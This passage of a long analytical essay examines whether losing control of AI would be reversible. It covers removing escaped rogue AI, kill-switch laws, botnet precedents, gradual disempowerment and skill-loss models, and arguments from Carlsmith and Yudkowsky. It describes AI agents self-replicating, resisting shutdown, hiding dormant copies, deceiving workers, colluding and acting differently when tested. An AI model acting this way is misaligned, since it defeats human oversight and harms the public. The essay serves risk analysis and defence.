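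Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless one with metal walls cuts the field to a tenth of its strength. Large data centres may be especially well shielded, so the attack could destroy the power supplies people need to fight the AI while sparing its computers. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for using this option would ever hold at once.

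Shutting down the internet would slow the spread of copies and make it harder for them to coordinate. The largest network operators could stop announcing routes to their networks, but the US government would have to control nearly all of these operators at once, and most are probably abroad. Disabling the system that translates web addresses into the numerical addresses computers use is more feasible, because nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are headquartered in the United States. However, stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

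The third way is to cut the internet's physical connections. More than 1,000 exchange points connect the world's networks, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 most important exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain. Any effective shutdown would seriously harm finance, public safety and essential services. The shutdown would not delete the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

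Vermeer's remaining option is to use AI against AI. One kind of program, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto as many machines as possible and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another would hunt down copies of the rogue AI and delete them. A hunter might need as much independence as its target to win, and people could then lose control of it too. The hunter would have a large advantage in computing power, because its owners could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to gather what it could from scattered machines. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but he still considers them highly speculative.

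He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution. This doesn't show that a global escape would be permanent, because he deliberately left out more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres, and assumed there would be no time to organise an international response. He expects that planning with other countries before a crisis would provide better options.

### Deciding when to act

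Gruetzemacher tries to match the response to the incident. He separates adversarial cases, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, in which systems interact too fast or people depend on them too much. He uses three classes that reflect how much infrastructure people would have to restrict.

| Class | Adversarial | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no major restrictions | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at checkpoints |
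| 1: substantial restrictions | Cutting networks, denying computing power, a coordinated international response | Shutdowns ordered by regulators, splitting up national networks |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast, the measures for accidents act automatically, and people can reset them quickly once the systems stop reinforcing each other's behavior. In an adversarial case, people would keep each restriction until they had confirmed that the threat was gone, because a system might leave dormant copies that restart when the restrictions end. Gruetzemacher notes that the only sure way to prevent this is to keep some restrictions indefinitely or replace the equipment, which he thinks people would be very unlikely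 to do.

OpenAI's July incident would have needed only a Class 0 response, since the company could stop its own agents. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't cover how people would detect an incident or verify what was happening. This is a serious gap because people would need to know whether a system was resisting them before they could choose a column in the table.

They would also have to decide how much damage justifies a shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes that the damage from the incident should be roughly as large as the damage from the response. Suppose closing a network would cost £10 billion, and an outbreak has done £10 million of damage, which doubles every day. The two figures would take ten days to match, and by then there might be a thousand times as many copies to find. A government that acted on a forecast could close the network on the first day, but if the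 forecast was wrong, it would have spent £10 billion responding to £10 million of damage.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

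Two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would let the Homeland Security secretary issue an emergency order if an AI system's unintended conduct caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The secretary could also act before anyone was hurt, for instance if a system sabotaged a shutdown instruction or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. Orders would have to be proportionate, and might begin by limiting access or computing power. The developer would have to carry them out, because the government would not have a switch of its own. Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

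The bill was still under consideration in mid-September, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) described substantive action in the near term as unlikely. The UK government had rejected a kill-switch amendment to its own cybersecurity bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government argued that Britain cannot simply turn AI off, and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere.

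Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason that a legal minimum could also become a false baseline that companies meet without doing more. The bill's reach is a larger problem for recovery, because it covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they operate and offer to outside users. A developer could obey an order within seconds and still be unable to control copies on stolen or rented machines.

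Reporting might also be too slow. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) describes a separate bill that would require developers to report a security breach or safety incident within seven days. In Palisade's experiment, a model copied itself through three countries in under three hours.

### What botnets and worms suggest

The closest precedents for removing an escaped system come from malicious software. Conficker, a worm that attacks Windows computers, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of machines within months. In 2009 a group of companies and researchers blocked the internet addresses it used to receive instructions, but about 400,000 computers were still infected in 2015.

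Other botnets came back after they seemed to have been shut down. Security companies disabled Kelihos, a spam network, in 2011, but new versions appeared, and it collapsed only in 2017, when police arrested the man who ran it. Police in several countries seized Emotet's servers in January 2021 and then used its own update system to remove it from infected computers, but it was spreading again by November.

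These cases suggest that removing every copy is very difficult, but it may not be necessary. Conficker's remaining copies did little harm without outside instructions. An AI agent is more dangerous in this respect because it makes its own decisions and can continue without orders. But it is more vulnerable than a worm because it needs chips to run, though a dormant copy of its weights might survive in storage.

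People also helped these programs survive. Kelihos and Emotet returned because their operators rebuilt them. A rogue AI might have no operator to arrest, and it would have to rebuild itself. Conficker lasted partly because owners never updated their infected machines, and governments had no reason to shut down whole networks to remove a mostly inactive worm. Its long survival is therefore much better evidence of how long people will tolerate a nuisance than of what they could remove in an emergency.

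### When an escape would be permanent

An AI system could be harder to remove than any worm has been, because it could plan for the clean-up. It might spread copies across more places than people could search, anticipate their next move and keep some copies inactive until the search was over. Delay would also help it, so persuading people to wait a few more days could be as useful to it as hiding from them. If the number of copies doubled every day, a daily search would have to remove more than half of them to shrink the population, but a weekly search would have to remove over 99%.

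However, the copies need chips and electricity, and people make and repair the equipment that provides both. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders don't have to outsmart a superintelligence if they can rely on physical and mathematical limits that it can't get round. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless hardware under human control regularly renewed their permission, and power stations could have manual shutdowns that no software could override. With measures like these, recovery might be very expensive rather than impossible, but only if people had installed them before the escape.

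*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that people can contain a superintelligence either at its source or when it tries to do harm. The second approach could protect people even if they never found every copy of the system. It would also help against someone who used an obedient AI to attack others.

Defenders would have AI too, as Hugging Face did in July. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* discusses the hope that AI systems loyal to people could fight as hard as rogue ones, so that the outcome would depend on how many systems each side had. The post casts doubt on this because it assumes that the loyal systems are perfectly aligned and never create anything that turns against people. The fighting might also do so much damage that regaining control would be worth little. But defenders' AI wouldn't need to be perfect to find stolen passwords or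 unusual electricity use, so this help is more plausible in a small outbreak than in a global war between AI systems.

Whether time favours the system also depends on how quickly it can improve. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model that flees its developer because it considers designing its own successor too risky, since the successor might not share its goals. Such a model could copy itself and acquire money while it was free, but it might not become much more capable, so defenders could catch up. If it could improve itself without risking its goals, it would become harder to stop the longer it stayed free.

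People are therefore likely to regain control of an escaped system while it depends on machines that they can find, have the authority to switch off, and can manage without until the search is over. Recovery becomes doubtful once the system runs on so many ordinary devices that nobody could disconnect them all. If it could also keep its chips and power supply working without human help, it might never have to give control back. The AI in Vermeer's scenario has that ability, but none of the agents in the incidents of 2026 came close to it.

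An escaped system's dependence on human labour is weaker protection than it sounds, because the system might pay people to do the work or deceive them into it. A technician who replaces a faulty chip may not know which program runs on it. The dependence helps only if workers can find out that they are working for the system and are willing to stop.

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a capable system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers and networks that people can identify. To regain control in that period, people would have to notice the escape in time, but OpenAI took weeks to act on the first signs of its agents' behaviour. People would also have to be able to withstand the disruption of a shutdown, which grows as hospitals, banks and power companies hand more of their work to AI.

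## Dependence on AI that cannot be undone

People could also lose the power to take control back from AI systems that have never escaped or disobeyed. Suppose AI agents have run a water company's pumps and valves for fifteen years. They would stop within a second if the manager told them to. But the engineers who once balanced the network by hand have retired, and the company hired no successors because the agents did the work. Stopping the agents would leave half a million people without water until somebody learned the job, so the manager doesn't give the order, even when she dislikes what the agents are doing.

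Part of her problem is the harm done by each day without water, which a spare reservoir might reduce. The other part is that nobody can replace the agents, and no one can train an experienced engineer by Friday, however much she spends. Some writers think whole societies could end up in her position.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI system trying to seize power. Its first premise is that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though imperfectly and not automatically.

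The second premise is that people steer these institutions both deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the institutions need their labour and cooperation. For example, a customer can buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to be paid, and she has money because she is paid for her own work. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at about 60% of national income for over a century.

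The third premise is that AI could remove this need. If companies no longer need workers, most people lose their income and their power to strike. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them content. Governments funded by oil have less reason to, and the same might be true of one funded by taxes on AI companies. Rulers also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might not refuse. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

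Fourth, these institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI would pursue those rewards more effectively.

The fifth premise is that the effects reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, which makes further replacement easier. Even a remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, citizens would rely on the state for food and rent, but it would no longer need revenue from them.

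Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people would eventually be unable to control resources or influence what happens. In the milder version, people live comfortably but decide nothing important. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities. The researchers call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", but leave where any tipping point lies as a question for research.

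Much of this argument depends on the third premise, which the comparison with oil states only partly supports. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. No country has lost nearly all paid work, so it is unknown whether institutions would survive that.

### Objections and replies

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the companies and the land. AI could invest on their behalf, and if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. He expects power to become concentrated among a few owners and officials, who would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to reach agreements. He guesses that, if AI systems are aligned, all humans losing power is about ten times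 less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

One reply is that ownership protects people only while a state enforces it. A worker whose savings are confiscated can start again, but someone who lives on investments can't. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, although he no longer decides how to spend them. But this example also suggests that people would notice such a loss, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

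Davidson seems right that the argument does not show how the last few powerful people would lose their position. Whether they would lose it makes little difference to everyone else, because a citizen who depends on systems owned by a dozen strangers can't take back control either.

He also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people would have to respond through the same institutions they were losing influence over. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks they underestimate the response, because in their account every feedback loop makes matters worse and hardly anybody fights back. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have gone on strike for rules on AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, Europe and China to adopt AI at different speeds, which makes a uniform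 global decline less likely.

This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast. It is weaker as reassurance, because a strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist before they became dispensable.

In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one reader argued that corrigibility would solve the problem. Corrigibility in the ordinary sense means accepting correction and shutdown. The water company's agents already accept both, so it would not help the manager, who needs engineers.

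Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, also finds nothing inherently wrong with deferring to a model. Deference becomes disempowering if, for example, it distorts what people believe or leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own. But even if AI makes good decisions today, people might not be able to take back control if its decisions became bad.

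### A model of lost skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, try to calculate when people would lose the skills they need to take over. Their model follows two quantities that run from 0 to 1: human skill, $H$, and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, $D$. The AI's capability is $K$, where 1 means as good as a fully skilled person. If everyone delegates at the average rate, the equations are

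$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta HD$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = D(1-D)\,[\gamma(K-H) + \delta D]$$

The first part of the top equation is learning, at rate $\alpha$. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The small number $\varepsilon$ allows a complete beginner to learn. The second part is forgetting, at rate $\beta$, which speeds up as people delegate more. In the lower equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are ($\gamma$) and when others are delegating too ($\delta$).

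Park and colleagues used these rules to simulate 100 people, adding random variation and occasional AI failures. Their simulated skill fell steeply over a narrow range of AI capability.

| AI capability, $K$ | Human skill at the end, $H$ |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

They call the point of steepest decline $K^*$ and put it at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. In the model, breadth matters as well as capability. Calculators are far better than people at arithmetic, but they never cause a general collapse because arithmetic is a tiny share of what people do.

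The threshold of 0.85 partly reflects how skilled and how reliant on AI people already were. In the equations without random variation, people who begin with 95% of full skill and delegate 2% of their tasks keep their skill at any $K$ below 1. Park and colleagues attribute the lower threshold in their simulations to random variation, but the simulated people also began with less skill (80%) and delegated more of their tasks (10%). With the paper's usual settings, people who start at those levels become dependent at $K = 0.85$ even in the equations without random variation.

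### Why going back is harder

A system shows hysteresis when reversing the change that pushed it into a new state does not bring it back. In this model, raising $K$ from 0.80 to 0.90 cuts skill from above 0.80 to 0.162. Lowering $K$ back to 0.80 doesn't restore skill, because people with so little of it still find the AI much better than themselves and keep delegating. Even without social pressure, $K$ would have to fall below 0.162 before they began to delegate less. With the usual amount of social pressure, once they delegated more than about 16% of their tasks, making the AI worse would not be enough to reduce delegation. They would keep using even a worthless AI because everyone else did, which is an implausible prediction about real people.

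A government could instead ban the AI, which sets $D$ to zero. Recovery would still be slow after a near-total loss, because people need some skill to build on when they learn. With the usual settings, people who delegate everything lose half their skill in about 23 units of time. Starting again from nothing, they need about 92 units to get back to half, and more than 50% of that time is spent reaching the first tenth. A partial loss is much easier to repair. Skill takes 23 units to fall from 50% to 25% and about 21 to recover to 50%.

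Park and colleagues describe a far slower recovery than this. They write that going from no skill to half of full skill would take about 2,000 units of time, but it would take only 1,000 even if learning never sped up from its initial rate. Elsewhere they give 77.8 units, which fits a start from 1% of full skill. They also say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. But if one unit is a month, their equations leave such a society with about 3% of its skill, and it gets back to half in five to six years, which is too long for a water company to wait but might not be for a country.

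Recovery also depends on what people keep. Raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.25 reduces the 77.8 units to 28. Manuals, training programmes and apprenticeships could have this effect, so a company that no longer employs engineers might still have good reason to pay for a school that trains them.

### How much practice would help

The model's best-known result is that people preserve 92% more skill if they do 20% of their tasks without AI. This is true at $K = 0.90$, but the baseline is very low. Skill ends at 0.305 instead of 0.159, still less than a third of full skill. To keep more than half, people have to do 40% of their tasks without AI. The paper's introduction says that the 20% rule preserves "the majority of human capability", but its own figures contradict this.

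Unreliable AI helps in the same way, since people have to practise whenever it breaks down. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, skill rose from 0.127 to 0.346. US regulators already recommend a planned version of this for airline pilots, with more flying by hand when their workload is low.

People might also use the time they save to improve at something else. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills and found that it worked only while the AI was good at just one of them. Once the AI was good at both, people lost both skills.

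### What rests on data

The evidence that people lose skills they delegate is reasonably good. In one study, students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17% lower than others in an exam without it. In another, experienced doctors found 21% fewer precancerous growths in unassisted bowel examinations after 12 weeks of working with AI. Park and colleagues calculated a forgetting rate from each result, and did the same for drivers who use satellite navigation and pilots who use autopilot. The pilots' rate assumes that a test failed by 38% of them shows a 38% loss of skill. Each rate was calculated from a single measurement, so their model's match with that measurement is not evidence that the model is correct.

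Park and colleagues also fitted the learning and forgetting equation to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, and it accounted for 94.6% of the variation. But they used internet access as a proxy for delegation, most of the scores predate modern AI, and school reforms or the pandemic may have contributed to the decline. The scores don't test the threshold either. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the slow recovery, which follow from the form of the equations. Skill did not collapse in any of these studies, and students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers showed no decline.

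Institutions may have a similar threshold, but the case for it is weaker still. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which an institution can't rebuild its ability to question AI decisions through its normal processes. With $C$ for that ability, $D$ for the share of decisions it delegates, and $u$ equal to 1 in a year when it doesn't use the ability and 0 otherwise, the main equation is

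$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - 0.08\,D_t - 0.09\,u_t)$$

In Sahoo's model, an institution that delegates everything loses 17% of its remaining ability, $C$, each year. Sahoo estimates that it would reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 8 to 50 years with other rates of loss. The model assumes that this loss is irreversible, because its equation has no way for $C$ to increase. Even if officials took back every decision and practised daily, $C$ would stay the same.

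Sahoo's historical test is US federal spending on prevention, which fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and did not recover when the economy did. This shows that budgets can stay low after a crisis, but the fall did not involve AI.

### A threshold that people could miss

Dependence on AI comes from how much people use it and what they stop doing for themselves. Whether people could remove an escaped system depends instead on its capabilities, the defences against it and its access to chips. People could become irreversibly dependent on a perfectly obedient system, and might avoid this with a much more capable one if they kept practising the skills it could replace.

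An escape is also more likely than gradual loss of control to produce a recognisable event, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many systems and no single defining event. Performance may even improve while the AI works. The doctors' loss of skill showed up only in examinations without AI, so an organisation that never switches its systems off has no direct way of knowing whether it could manage without them.

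Park and colleagues' estimates of $K$ show how easily people could miss the threshold. They divided AI models' scores on four tests of knowledge, programming, medicine and law by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. Exam scores probably exaggerate how well a model does a job, as Park and colleagues concede, and in that case nobody knows the true value of $K$. If the estimates are accurate, the threshold was passed in 2023 without anyone noticing.

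Dependence on AI at least allows more time to respond than an agent's escape would, because people in a profession lose their skills over years, while copies of an escaped agent can spread in hours.

### Whether "irreversible" is the right word

Sienicki and Sienicki say that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose meaningful influence and also permanently lose every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that test. The water company couldn't tolerate stopping its agents tonight, but it could phase them out over five years by training ten engineers alongside them and handing over the network one district at a time, which would be expensive. In most cases like this, "costly to reverse" is the more accurate description, and it also encourages people to ask what the cost is and how to reduce it.

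People have reversed entrenched technical choices before, even when it was expensive. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before its Civil War, and Jedlička describes how the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Companies switched to it even though they had built track and trains for other gauges.

Dependence on AI is better described as irreversible when nobody is in a position to pay to reverse it. A water company that trained spare engineers would have higher costs than its rivals, so it might need a law that made them all do it. If the government relied on the same AI companies for revenue and advice, it might never pass that law. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of irreversibility, which comes more from losing the ability to make a collective decision than from losing any particular skill.

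Dependence on AI could also fairly be called irreversible if so many people would die during the changeover that no society could accept it. The number of deaths would depend on how soon people began. Retired engineers can still train successors this year, but in twenty years there may be nobody left who can teach them.

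## Why irreversibility matters in arguments about AI risk

If the water company can train new engineers in five years, its mistake has a price and an end date. If nobody could ever run the pumps again without the agents, customers a century later would still be paying for it. Many arguments for extreme caution about AI depend on this difference. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. People might lose control of advanced AI systems.
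2. The loss would last.
3. The longer it lasted, the more harm it would do.
4. People would not get a second attempt.
5. Developers must therefore prove that such a system is safe before they build or release it.

The conclusion is much stricter than ordinary safety rules. People lose control of cars and bonfires every day, yet nobody has to prove that a match is safe before striking it. Claims that a loss of control over AI would be permanent are meant to explain why AI should be treated differently.

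### Permanence by definition

Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, would be horrible, but he called such disasters endurable because humanity could eventually recover.

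Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* sets beside Bostrom's. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways of getting stuck in a bad future: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia from which nobody can escape.

A loss of control fits these definitions only if it is both permanent and very bad. The limerick model can't be recalled but is harmless, and the hospital got its network back on the third day. Calling an AI takeover an existential catastrophe therefore assumes that it would be permanent, so the label isn't evidence that it would be.

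The definitions also leave some cases unclear. Suppose AI systems take over and people have a 10% chance of ever regaining control. If "catastrophe" means that humanity's potential has actually been lost, nobody can tell whether the takeover is a catastrophe until people either regain control or die out. If it means a large fall in the expected value of the future, the takeover is a catastrophe from the first day. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys both approaches. The expected-value definition seems more useful for making decisions, because people have to choose before they know how things will end. It also means that the argument doesn't need certainty about permanence, since a 90% chance of never recovering is nearly as bad as a 100% chance.

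### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the case for AI in unusual detail. He asks how likely it is that all of the following will happen by 2070:

- People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power over humans would do for those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power.
- People have strong incentives to build and use them.
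- It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
- Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Their power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
- This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later. He could have found every step plausible and still reached a low total, because six steps that are each 60% likely, given the ones before, have about a 5% chance of all happening.

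Carlsmith thinks a loss of control could last because of the kind of damage involved. A crashed plane stays where it fell. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking system would also be trying to spread and to avoid the people containing it. He thinks an engineered virus is a closer comparison, since it becomes harder to contain the further it gets. Engineers made planes safe partly by learning from crashes, but they can't learn that way from a virus that might kill nearly everyone. He thinks a building that stored such a virus should be able to withstand a nuclear attack, which a bridge doesn't need to do.

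The word "might" is the weakest part of the argument, because an irreversible outcome justifies special precautions only if it is likely enough to worry about. In a later essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith points out that anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it isn't poisoned. They couldn't learn from being wrong, but they drink anyway because poison is so unlikely.

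Companies also have good reasons to keep that likelihood low. Carlsmith notes that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes cost about $20 billion in direct costs, and that nobody would buy a household robot that killed cats. But these incentives work best against faults that people can see. He worries most about systems that behave well enough in tests to be worth selling. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests revealed faults, but would have had no such reason to hold back a model that hid the same faults.

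### How duration multiplies harm

Suppose people lose control of an AI system and have the same chance, $q$, of regaining it each year. The loss then lasts $1/q$ years on average, which is 10 years if the chance is 10% and 1,000 years if it is 0.1%. If each year is equally bad, the second loss does 100 times as much harm on average as the first, even if both begin with the same event.

Even a small doubt about recovery can therefore have a large effect on the expected duration of a loss of control. If an official is 99% sure that the yearly chance of recovery is 10%, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is only 0.1%, the expected duration is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 20 years. About half of that total comes from the 1% case.

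This makes the argument powerful, but also dependent on a number that nobody has measured. The philosopher Christian Tarsney raises a related problem in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), which examines the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's choices. The difference an action makes may not last, because a later event can cancel it. An AI takeover would stop making a difference if people regained control, but also if a war or a pandemic would have destroyed humanity anyway. If the yearly chance of recovery were 0.1%, and nothing else could cancel the difference, it would last 1,000 years on average. Adding a 1% yearly chance of such a war or pandemic would reduce that to about 91 years.

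Tarsney finds that efforts to influence the far future can still have the highest expected value, though on some assumptions this depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), David Thorstad argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should expect less benefit from saving it. If every century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would survive only four more full centuries on average. Preventing a catastrophe this century would then gain humanity a few hundred years. The gain would reach billions of years only if the danger dropped sharply and stayed low, and Thorstad thinks the arguments for this are weak. Some people expect advanced AI to reduce the other dangers, but that would help only if people remained in a position to benefit.

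These are good reasons to distrust very large numbers, but four centuries of human life is still a great deal to lose. The assumption of a constant chance of recovery may also be too optimistic. If the chance were 10% in the first year but halved every year afterwards, as people lost skills and the system gained resources, there would be about an 81% chance that people never regained control.

### Whether a longer loss is a worse one

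A longer loss of control does more harm only if the added years are bad, and people might permanently lose control of systems that still treated them well. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that AI systems impose on humans, and he doesn't assume that humans should always keep power. Some people would consider it a grave harm to have no say in their future, however comfortable they were. Others would mind much less, so a longer loss would not be much worse for them.

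People disagree about how bad extinction would be partly because they disagree about who counts. Suppose everyone alive would otherwise have lived another 40 years. On a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist, each of them loses 40 years, whether humanity would have lasted another century or another billion years. On an impersonal view, the loss also includes all the later generations who would have lived, so how long humanity would have lasted matters enormously. The usual argument that extinction is especially bad because it is permanent relies on the impersonal view, though killing eight billion people is a catastrophe on either view.

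### The value of keeping a choice open

Irreversibility can also matter when the stakes are modest. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on a natural area. A government that floods a valley for a dam can't get the valley back. If it waits, it may learn how much the valley is worth and can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of waiting quasi-option value. Henry showed that people who ignore what they might learn will choose the irreversible option too often.

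Suppose a company could deploy an AI system that yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the system proves uncontrollable, in which case it causes a loss of 150 in the second period instead of yielding 10. The table compares the company's choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now, with the option of withdrawing a bad system for 5 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 | 18.5 |
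| Deploy now, with no way to withdraw it | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 4 |
| Wait one period and learn whether the system is controllable | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Wait one period and learn nothing | Do not deploy | 0 |

If the company can withdraw the system, it should deploy now, because deploying has an expected value of 18.5 and waiting has an expected value of 9. If it can't, the expected value of deploying is only 4, so it should wait. A manager who checked only that the benefits exceeded the risks would wrongly approve deployment in the second case, because its expected value is still positive.

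A company that waits can learn more before it decides, which adds 9 to the value of waiting. This is the quasi-option value. If the manager ignores it, deploying a system that the company can't withdraw looks better than waiting by 4. He should deploy only if that advantage is more than 9.

If the company would learn nothing by waiting, deploying now becomes the better choice, with an expected value of 4. Deploying in the second period would have an expected value of 9 − 15, or −6, so a company that waited would never deploy, and waiting would be worth 0. Waiting is valuable in this example only because the company can learn something before deciding.

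The decision also depends on the size of the disaster. With the other figures unchanged, waiting to learn is better than irreversible deployment if the loss from a disaster exceeds 100. Above 190, deployment has a negative expected value, and the manager's simple check would reject it. Quasi-option value therefore changes the decision only between those two figures. The loss from human extinction would be far above that range, so at a 10% risk the simple check would be enough to reject deployment.

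### The claim that there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that people must make superintelligence safe on their "first critical try", as he put it in *AGI Ruin* (2022). *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) explains the idea more fully. In his argument, a project gets only one attempt if a bad enough failure would rule out a second attempt, even if people survive many small failures along the way.

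His examples come mostly from war and spaceflight. France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border forts, in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. Its generals expected a German attack through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days and probably a week, leaving time to move troops. The Germans came through faster than that, and France fell. France as a whole had only one chance to hold out, even though its soldiers had many chances to fight German soldiers.

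NASA's Viking 1 lander had been on Mars for six years when its engineers sent a software update to protect the battery. They had designed the lander to accept updates because nobody could go there to repair it. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Anyone who plans to fix an AI system after release could face the same problem if a fault affects the means of fixing it.

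The loss of another probe, Mars Observer, illustrates the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993 after 11 months in space, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had slowly leaked past a valve and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test parts of the probe in a vacuum chamber, but it could not reproduce 11 months without gravity.

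Yudkowsky thinks the difference between the test and the real thing would be much larger for AI. People can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone. A capable system that reasons well will know when it is too weak to win, and may behave differently once it is strong enough. He compares this to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars after watching them handle ten dollars.

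Yudkowsky's examples show that this sort of failure can happen, but not how often, because he chose projects that went wrong. Carlsmith cites the moon landing as a hard technical problem that people got right first time after practising in safer conditions. One reader who replied to Yudkowsky's post added that the German attack in 1940 was also a single attempt, and it worked. Another asked whether an AI system trying to take over would also have only one attempt. If so, the difficulty of getting things right first time should count against the system too.

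### When an attempt becomes critical

Carlsmith defines the "critical" moment as the first time that AI systems could disempower all of humanity if they tried. From then on, people's safety depends on the systems choosing not to try, and no longer on their being unable to succeed. People might not know that the moment had arrived.

Carlsmith thinks people may be able to prevent any single system from ever becoming able to take over alone, by keeping power spread widely enough and improving their defences. It is harder to prevent a group of systems from becoming able to take over together, because people may need some powerful agents to restrain others, and those agents could join the group. Cutting off private communication between agents would help, at least until the agents became much more capable than people.

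Systems might also take over without cooperating. If many of them independently sought power within a few days, people might not be able to deal with them all, but if the attempts came six months apart, people could recover from one before the next began. The number of chances people get therefore depends partly on their own choices. If they can contain one failed system at a time, they might never face a failure they can't reverse.

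Yudkowsky says plans like this counteract the danger without removing it, as wings do with an aircraft's weight. That seems right, but counteracting a danger can be enough, as it is for most airline passengers.

### Whether small failures teach enough

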